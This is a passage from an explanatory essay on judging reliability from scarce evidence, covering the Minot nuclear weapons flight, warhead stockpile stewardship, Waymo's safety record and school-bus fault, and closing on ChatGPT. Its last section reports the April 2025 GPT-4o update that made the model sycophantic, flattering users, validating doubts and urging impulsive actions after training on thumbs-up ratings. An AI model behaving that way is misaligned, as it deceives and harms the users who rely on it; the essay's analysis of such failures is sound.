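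When the Defense Department's requirements for warheads conflict, designers must put nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth, after size and weight and the prevention of plutonium scatter. This ranking is sensible when the loss of reliability is small and known, but it doesn't help designers deal with a loss that nobody has noticed.

War planners can compensate for duds they know about. If 5% of warheads fail at random, aiming two at each target leaves one target in 400 untouched. If the true rate is 50%, the same plan leaves one in four untouched, a hundred times as many. Sending a third or fourth warhead would help, but planners would have no reason to unless they knew about the fault.

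The faulty W47s probably did not weaken deterrence while the fault was secret, because Soviet leaders had no more reason than American ones to doubt the warheads. Users of an ordinary product with this many defects would have complained within days. The Navy could have discovered the defect through use only in a nuclear war, after deterrence had already failed.

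## The 2007 Minot error, and keeping weapons ready without testing them

The skills of the people who handle warheads can decay unnoticed, like corrosion inside a warhead that no one has opened. On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its left wing. The crew thought the missiles carried dummy warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, no nuclear-armed bomber was known to have crossed US airspace without special high-level authorization in nearly 40 years.

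### How the warheads left the bunker

The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and Minot's crews were removing the warheads before shipping the missiles to Barksdale for storage. The missiles traveled in packages of six called pylons, one under each wing of a B-52. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, traces the error to a change of schedule. Staff at Minot replaced one pylon on the original list with another because some of the second pylon's parts were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews fetched the pylon on the old list, which still had its warheads.

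Live and dummy missiles sat in the same bunker and looked the same from outside. Crews had once marked a pylon of dummies with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 crews at Minot used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. Workers could see what was inside each missile through a window the size of a postage stamp.

People at Minot had at least seven chances to catch the mistake. Senator Carl Levin went through most of them at a February 2008 hearing, which the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

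| Who | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the bunker | Check every missile before any other work began, which takes about 45 minutes | Did not check properly |
| Tow crew | Wait for that check, then look at the payload themselves | Hitched up the trailer during the check and did not look |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any discrepancy | Noticed that the pylon number was wrong and did not tell the supervisor |
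| Munitions control center | Look up the pylon in a database before letting it move | Did not look it up |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not verify it |
| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Spot-checked the right-hand pylon only |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that someone had checked each missile, and log it | Did neither |

The crews had entered the bunker soon after nine on the morning of 29 August and finished loading the plane at 5:12 that afternoon. The plane stood on the tarmac overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. After it landed at Barksdale at 11:23 the next morning, the aircrew went to lunch, and the plane waited another nine hours. That evening a Barksdale transport crew, following normal procedure, noticed something unusual about the missiles. A supervisor secured them more than 36 hours after they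 had left the bunker.

Air Force generals told the Senate that the weapons were never armed and that the pylon had no power. Levin asked whether a crash could have scattered plutonium, as at Palomares, and the Air Force witnesses did not know. They later wrote that a release was highly unlikely because these warheads contained insensitive high explosive. This safety feature was built into the warheads, so it kept working even though nobody nearby knew they were there, whereas guards protect a weapon from theft only if someone knows to post them.

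The checks were not independent, because everyone doing them believed the missiles were dummies, so they were weaker than they looked on paper. Minot had already shipped more than 200 missiles, or at least 34 pylons, and its crews "knew the drill by heart", in the newspaper's words. By the rule of three, 34 correct pylons show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 9% would be wrong. The crews must have felt they had much better evidence than that, and each was also reassured that an earlier crew had let the pylon through.

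### What the inquiries blamed

The Air Force first blamed carelessness. At the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton listed five procedural errors and called the flight an "isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen. When reporters repeatedly asked why the airmen had skipped the checks, he kept citing a lack of attention to detail. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis objected to the word "isolated" in *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007), because every organization has accidents, even if they are rare. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's investigation, later estimated that about 25 people had failed to do something they were supposed to do, which makes it unlikely that the errors were just individual carelessness that happened to coincide.

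The Defense Science Board panel, led by the retired general Larry Welch, concluded that attention to nuclear weapons had fallen steeply since the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general ran Strategic Air Command, whose main mission was nuclear war. By 2007 the Air Force had abolished that command, and in most headquarters the most senior person who worked on nuclear weapons every day was a colonel or a mid-level civilian. At Strategic Command, the joint headquarters that took over the nuclear role, 24 offices shared the work.

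Bombers came off alert in 1991, and most of the people handling their weapons in 2007 had never experienced nuclear alert. B-52 crews and weapon handlers estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. New B-52 crews trained for it in a single simulator session, with instructors who were not qualified for nuclear missions. Crews loaded nuclear weapons only as an exercise, taking them out, hanging them on a plane and putting them back. According to the Air Force's own review, the service had been at war for 17 years with a shrinking number of airmen, so conventional bombing had crowded out nuclear practice.

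The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed, reached a similar verdict later in 2008. It described a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. Welch's panel also found that the Navy's submarine force and the crews of the land-based missiles had kept their focus on nuclear weapons, while the bomber force, where the error happened, had not.

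### Was it really a loss of skill?

The comparison supports the inquiries' explanation, but missile units had also kept a rule that bomber units had dropped. Whenever a missile warhead changed hands, both sides checked its serial number and signed a form. The units differed because missile warheads regularly traveled off base. Signing for a serial number makes it much harder to assume that someone else has looked, so this rule alone might have prevented the flight, however little interest the crews had. Welch's panel could reply that dropping the rule was itself a sign of declining attention, and it recommended bringing the signed handover back.

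Minot's crews were also well practiced at the job they got wrong. They had been moving these missiles for months and had developed shortcuts along the way. Towing a pylon without checking it saved time and did no harm as long as the pylon held dummies. Practice improves a skill when people can see the consequences of their mistakes, which is why an alert crew got better at midair refueling. Skipping a check on a dummy has no visible consequence, so repetition made the crews faster but less careful.

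No one measured a decline either. Minot had usually received favorable inspection reports, but inspectors scheduled their visits up to 18 months ahead, and commanders could put forward their best people. Some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* quotes Welch telling senators that "the scope is too thin". If inspections could not detect skipped checks in 2007, favorable reports from earlier years are weak evidence that crews were doing the checks properly then. The case for decline therefore relies on interviews and organization charts, which show that attention fell but not how often crews made mistakes.

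The Cold War record is also a reason for doubt, because Weaver's long list of 1950s accidents comes from a time when nuclear weapons were the Air Force's highest priority. But crews flew with weapons aboard far more often then, and a crash is a different kind of failure from losing track of a warhead. Levin said at the hearing that no breach of nuclear procedure on this scale had happened before. That is probably true as far as the public record goes, although Sagan had found many lapses that the record once omitted.

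In March 2008 the Pentagon announced that it had sent Taiwan four nose-cone components for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The parts had come from F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming and passed through a warehouse in Utah, according to Randolph's *DoD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*. Gates, whose findings appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case*, saw the mistake as a symptom of falling standards in the missile force, which Welch's panel had described as tightly focused a few months earlier. The 2008 silo fire that went unnoticed for five days was also at Warren. Weaver lists a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, stale air, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition and a lot of duct tape among its causes. The fire looks more like one of Perrow's unplanned interactions than a result of forgotten skill.

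In 2014 the Air Force discovered that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed their careers depended on scoring 100%. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews, one led by Welch and a retired admiral. Hagel revealed that crews at three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, sending it between bases by courier. These crews had never come off alert. The equipment shortage was what one would expect of a neglected mission, but the cheating came from too much pressure to look perfect.

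In *The Minot Investigations*, Hans Kristensen, who tracked nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, accepted that skill had declined but thought the reason was that nuclear weapons mattered less to American security. He accused the task force Gates had appointed of using the incident to promote new weapons, such as a replacement for an aging nuclear cruise missile. He objected more to the remedy than to the diagnosis. When a mission gets little attention, the country can give it more, or it can give up the parts it no longer needs and have fewer weapons to look after.

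Gates chose to focus more attention on nuclear weapons. The Air Force's civilian head and its top general resigned in June 2008, and that October the service announced a new Global Strike Command to control its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. Welch had warned the Senate that earlier fixes "didn't endure". His panel had found deficiencies repeatedly since 1992, and each time the military corrected them and then lost interest.

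### Judging a warhead without exploding it

The people who certify warheads have had even less chance to practice. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since 1993 it has relied on a program called stockpile stewardship, now run by the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

The program starts with inspection, the method that exposed the faulty W47. Each year technicians withdraw a few warheads of each type and take them apart at the Pantex plant in Texas. They examine the parts for cracks and corrosion and run some of them until they break. The military also flies some warheads on real missiles and bombers, with instruments in place of the nuclear material. For many years the standard sample was 11 warheads of each type per year. Two years of samples would have about a 90% chance of revealing a fault present in 10% of the warheads,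 but only about a 20% chance of revealing one present in 1% of them.

Other work studies the first millionths of a second after the explosives fire. In subcritical experiments in Nevada, scientists use conventional explosives to compress plutonium in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Supercomputers simulate the rest, and scientists check the simulations against data from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the country carried out before the moratorium. For 2027, the NNSA asked Congress for $4.57 billion for research and certification, which includes subcritical tests and studies of aging plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A startup is also building a fusion plant in Albuquerque to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news'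 *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

All of this feeds into an annual assessment. The law requires the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command to report on the weapons and say whether a nuclear test is needed to settle any doubt (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

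### Margin divided by uncertainty

The laboratories organize much of this evidence using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each step in the explosion, scientists estimate how well the weapon will perform and the lowest performance at which the step would still succeed. The margin, M, is the difference between these two estimates, and the uncertainty, U, is how far off they could plausibly be. If M divided by U is above one, the margin is larger than the plausible error, and scientists want the ratio to be comfortably above one.

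Real values are secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warhead's first stage must release at least 6 kilotons to ignite the second, and the best prediction is 8 kilotons. The margin is 2 kilotons. The prediction could be off by 0.8 kilotons and the minimum by 0.6. If those errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

U = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, so M/U = 2.0 / 1.0 = 2.0

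Twenty years later, inspectors find changes in the aging warhead that lower the prediction to 7.5 kilotons, and the scientists add an uncertainty of 0.75 for effects of age that they don't fully understand:

U = √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so M/U = 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2

The weapon should still work, but the ratio is a reason for the laboratory to act. Its engineers could raise the margin, for example by refilling the warhead more often with tritium, a gas that boosts the first stage and decays within years. Or its scientists could lower the uncertainty through experiments on old plutonium. The method is useful for deciding which would help more and which warhead needs work first.

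The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If all three might point the same way, perhaps because they come from the same computer program, the cautious choice is to add them. That raises U to 2.15 and lowers the ratio to 0.7, so the same warhead no longer passes. The ratio alone also doesn't give the probability of success, which depends on how U is defined. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.2 means about an 11% chance that the first stage will fall short when U is one standard deviation, and under 1% when U is two.

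### What critics doubt

Some experts contend that only explosive tests can establish that old warheads work (Landay, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*). Their best historical evidence is probably the W52, which proved far too weak when Los Alamos finally exploded one. A ratio of margin to uncertainty covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of. For example, a ratio calculated for the W47 before anyone found its corrosion would have looked fine.

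Supporters of stewardship have a good answer to part of this. Scientists in the early 1960s had neither today's computers nor data from the hundreds of tests that came later, and the W52's designers had changed its explosive. Test explosions also never proved reliability statistically. Even ten successful tests of a design, more than most designs got, would show only with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 26%. Confidence in the arsenal always came mostly from understanding the physics and inspecting the parts.

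That answer is weaker for warheads that differ from any the country has tested. Each refurbishment moves a weapon a little further from its tested design, and some analysts worry that entirely new designs could lead to demands for new tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In 2026, the NNSA was working on seven warhead modernization programs.

Disuse may matter most for the scientists' judgment. Designers used to learn within a day whether they had correctly predicted the result of a nuclear test. Someone who was 30 at the last test is now 64, and most of today's designers have never had a prediction about a whole weapon checked by a nuclear explosion. Subcritical experiments still give them unexpected results on parts of the problem, so they are much better placed than Minot's crews, who saw no consequences from their shortcuts. But the directors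 who assess the warheads also run the laboratories that designed them, and nobody outside can check by experiment whether their overall confidence is justified.

### The argument over testing in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it already does so constantly in nonexplosive ways. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others missile launches, and officials' later statements didn't settle the matter.

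The officials responsible for the warheads have not asked for explosive testing. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said at his confirmation hearing that he would "not advise" resuming it. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the nuclear forces, endorsed the latest annual certification before the Senate in 2026. Salem (2026) reported in *Wright* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright saw no need for explosive testing either. Wright and Williams acknowledged that the president could choose to test anyway, and a State Department official declined to rule it out.

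The strongest reasons for testing now are political. Washington accuses Russia and China of secret low-yield tests in 2019 and 2020, which both countries deny and some experts dispute. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. President Putin responded to Trump's order by asking his officials for proposals of their own. But specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. China has carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States at least 1,000, so China would have more to learn from each new test.

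By late 2026 the United States had set off no nuclear explosion since the order. Congress had asked what a full-scale test would cost and how long it would take to prepare, according to The Washington Times (2025), and some Republican Senate offices had considered improving readiness for very small explosive tests. *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing that year. In September the NNSA (2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting other countries' small tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a nuclear blast muffled by an underground cavity, the kind of test that China is accused of hiding. *US and China discussing reciprocal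 nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October the administration was seeking to exchange visits to nuclear sites with China.

A simple test would take six to ten months to prepare, and a full underground test 24 to 36 months, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). A full test ordered at the end of 2026 could therefore not happen before the end of 2028, and most of the people preparing it would be doing so for the first time.

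## Driverless cars: a safety record built from millions of miles

No American warhead designer has seen a warhead explode since 1992, but the designers of a driverless taxi can observe how it performs on every trip. Waymo, the self-driving arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars can request information from a remote worker when a scene is confusing. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal government and also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

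### How far is far enough?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was safe. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock started with the best possible case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. By the rule of three, it would have to travel this far to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers:

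3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so a fleet that injured nobody could show that it matched the human injury rate after about 4 million miles.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million. Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that a fleet with no deaths is no worse. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the better fleet about 44, a gap only just larger than chance could plausibly produce.

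*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, the carmaker Volvo and Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, had based such figures on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. It proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The totals are also large because they assume only a small improvement over human drivers. A fleet with one-fifth the death rate of human drivers would have about a 75% chance of being shown to be safer within 435 million miles.

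### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. It divides the number of crashes it has reported to the regulator, whoever was at fault, by its driverless miles. For the human rate, it takes police records of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and divides the number of crashes by the miles people drove there. It then adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

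For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo also raises the human rate by almost half, because drivers don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. The results through June 2026 follow. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
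|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The range for serious injuries is wider because it depends on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement. For every kind of injury except fatal ones, there is now enough evidence to say that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the same places.

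Waymo employees wrote the comparison, using a method that goes back to a 2023 study of the first 7.14 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who were also Waymo employees. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this literature, gives their result as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Journals have since published that study and a later one covering 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the underlying data.

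The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, provided an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from the same federal crash reports but handled the differences in reporting by reading each account and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors. Two of the three had to agree. Of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, they judged that 159 might have been worth reporting, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

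Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was about 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% range 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main cause in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. They had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because nobody else counts the miles.

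Fifty million miles were too few to show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo had three such crashes over that distance, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the uncertainty ranged from 62% lower to 269% higher. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo now reports nine cyclist crashes with injuries, where it would expect 65 from human drivers.

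### Which human drivers?

Both studies find that Waymo is safer, but they use very different human crash rates for comparison. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense districts, because the gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 and the institute, which covered the whole urban area, found 1.27.

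Each study also counts Waymo's crashes in a way that fits its benchmark. The comparison least favorable to Waymo sets its higher crash rate, 0.67 per million miles, against the lower human rate. Even then, Waymo's rate is 55% lower. Waymo therefore has an advantage with either benchmark, but the size of that advantage depends on which one is used.

Another criticism is that the average driver is a poor standard. The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that a service is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. But even if careful drivers would have avoided half of the human injury crashes, Waymo's 183 would still be 64% fewer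 than the remaining 512.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with modern safety equipment, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82%.

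### What the miles say about deaths

At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet should have passed RAND's 275 million in July 2026. That figure is RAND's best case, which assumes no deaths, and the fleet's record includes one. In January 2025 a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot accidents. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault.

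RAND's figure counts deaths, and a crash often involves two or more vehicles, so it is fairer to compare how often a vehicle is in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 such cases in 222 billion miles of human driving. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars were in at least one and probably no more than three, because any deaths are counted among its three most serious crashes. One fatal crash would be just enough to show an advantage over human drivers with 95% confidence, but two would not. The human figure also includes faster roads than Waymo's cars usually take, so six may be too many to expect.

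Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason for optimism, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the simulation could include only kinds of crash that human drivers had already had.

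### What companies must report

In 1959 a Sandia engineer had to ask the armed services to share their accident records. Since 2021, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required driverless car companies to report any crash in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first the rule covered any physical contact, even a parking gate touching the roof. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to the one police forces use.

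Crash reports can reach regulators quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that day, and the agency received the formal report five days later and opened an investigation.

The system still has gaps. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies also black out part, and sometimes all, of their accounts. The biggest gap is that the rule does not require companies to report miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies release little or none, so researchers can calculate a full crash rate only for Waymo.

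### The school bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to clear the road while children were getting on or off.

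Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's own monitoring detected this event, the first that the company later linked to the fault. That month an Atlanta television station also broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, listing "Media Reports" as the reason in its file.

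Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo validated the change, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because they all already had the new software.

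The correction took eight weeks from the first known event to the last car. Sandia's engineers asked for better switches in the older bombs in 1974, and half the stockpile still lacked the new design in 1990. Waymo could move so fast because it owns every car and can change them all remotely, which is also how the fault had spread to the whole fleet within weeks.

But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed its cars now handled buses better than people did.

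On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the worker made the mistake.

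The safety researcher Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the problem. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of cars involved at 2,895. Waymo says it has not received a school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

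None of the cases linked to the fault ended in a collision, so the fault did not show up in Waymo's crash rates. People found it because school buses carry cameras, a television station had video and Waymo was monitoring its own cars. A similar fault in a place without cameras could have lasted longer. No one publishes how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet, so it is hard to say how often the cars failed.

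### One accident at Cruise

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its driverless service within weeks of one accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to prosecutors that the report was false. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit in the month of the accident, and the company stopped driverless operations everywhere.

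Teoh and colleagues found 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that might have been worth reporting to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. Without Cruise's full mileage, nobody can calculate comparable crash rates, so these counts cannot show whether Cruise was more dangerous. One severe injury would not have settled the question either, but the accident revealed a particular failure, in which a car kept moving with a person beneath it, much as Goldsboro had revealed the weakness of the safing pins.

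The false report did a different kind of damage, because a regulator that learns about crashes mainly from the companies has little reliable information about a company it no longer believes. Waymo told the regulator about the child in Santa Monica the same day and kept operating, but that child had only minor injuries, so the two cases do not prove that honest reporting alone keeps a service running. Uber's self-driving program also ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

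### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because smaller subsets would contain too few crashes to compare. It points out that researchers also group systems from several carmakers when they study automatic braking.

The school bus fault shows the risk of judging new software by the record of earlier versions. The fault first appeared with the August 2025 release, so the roughly 100 million miles that earlier versions had driven did not reveal it. An old record is evidence about new software only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, and an update meant to improve one behavior can make another worse.

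Crashes overall have shown no such break. In *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, the newsletter Understanding AI reported Waymo's figures through June 2025 as 34 airbag crashes over 96 million miles, compared with 159 expected for human drivers. Subtracting these from the 2026 totals leaves about 46 crashes over the next 175 million miles, compared with about 278 expected for human drivers. Waymo therefore had 79% fewer crashes than expected for human drivers in the first period and 83% fewer in the second. If Waymo counted the same way both times, its updates have not made the cars worse on average.

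How long it takes to establish a new release's safety record depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's fleet now drives nearly 4 million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo could probably tell within about a month. Nearly four weeks without a serious injury would show that the new version was still better than human drivers on that measure, but Waymo would probably need more than a year to notice that its own very low rate had doubled. To establish a record on deaths by RAND's measure, a single version would have to run unchanged for about two years, even if it had only one fatal crash in that time.

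A new city raises the same problem. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and had about seven injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 56. That is strong evidence that it reduces injury crashes there. It had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two, so even if Waymo were no safer than they are, it would have had a 15% chance of having none. The evidence that Waymo prevents serious injuries in Atlanta therefore comes mainly from Phoenix and California.

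Insurers call the weight they give to such borrowed experience its credibility. If each mile driven elsewhere counts as a tenth of an Atlanta mile, human drivers would have had the equivalent of about 7.5 serious crashes and Waymo 0.3, which is still strong evidence that Waymo is safer. If each outside mile counts as only a hundredth, the human figure falls to about 2.5, too few to rule out luck. The right weight depends on how much Atlanta differs from the other cities, and people have to judge that difference before the local miles have been driven.

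The existing miles provide little or no evidence about some driving conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited distances. A larger fleet would gather evidence faster elsewhere. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Waymo planned a fleet of 20,000 cars, five times its present size, which could cover 435 million miles in about five months. Many of those cars would drive in cities where Waymo has no record yet.

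## ChatGPT: small failure rates among hundreds of millions of users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022, accumulates experience much faster than any fleet of cars. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. But passers-by can't film a conversation that goes wrong as they can a car crash, and the person it harms may not notice.

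### The update of April 2025

OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT several times a year, often without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million.

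An update further trains a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores well on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model became sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated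 their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests missed this. Results from the automated tests, which covered areas such as math, coding and chat, looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions, a small number of people tried the update and liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users in the test were also more likely to come back every day.

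None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival company, had built such a test in 2022. The only warning came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who tried the new version and said it felt off. Managers trusted the test results and released it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

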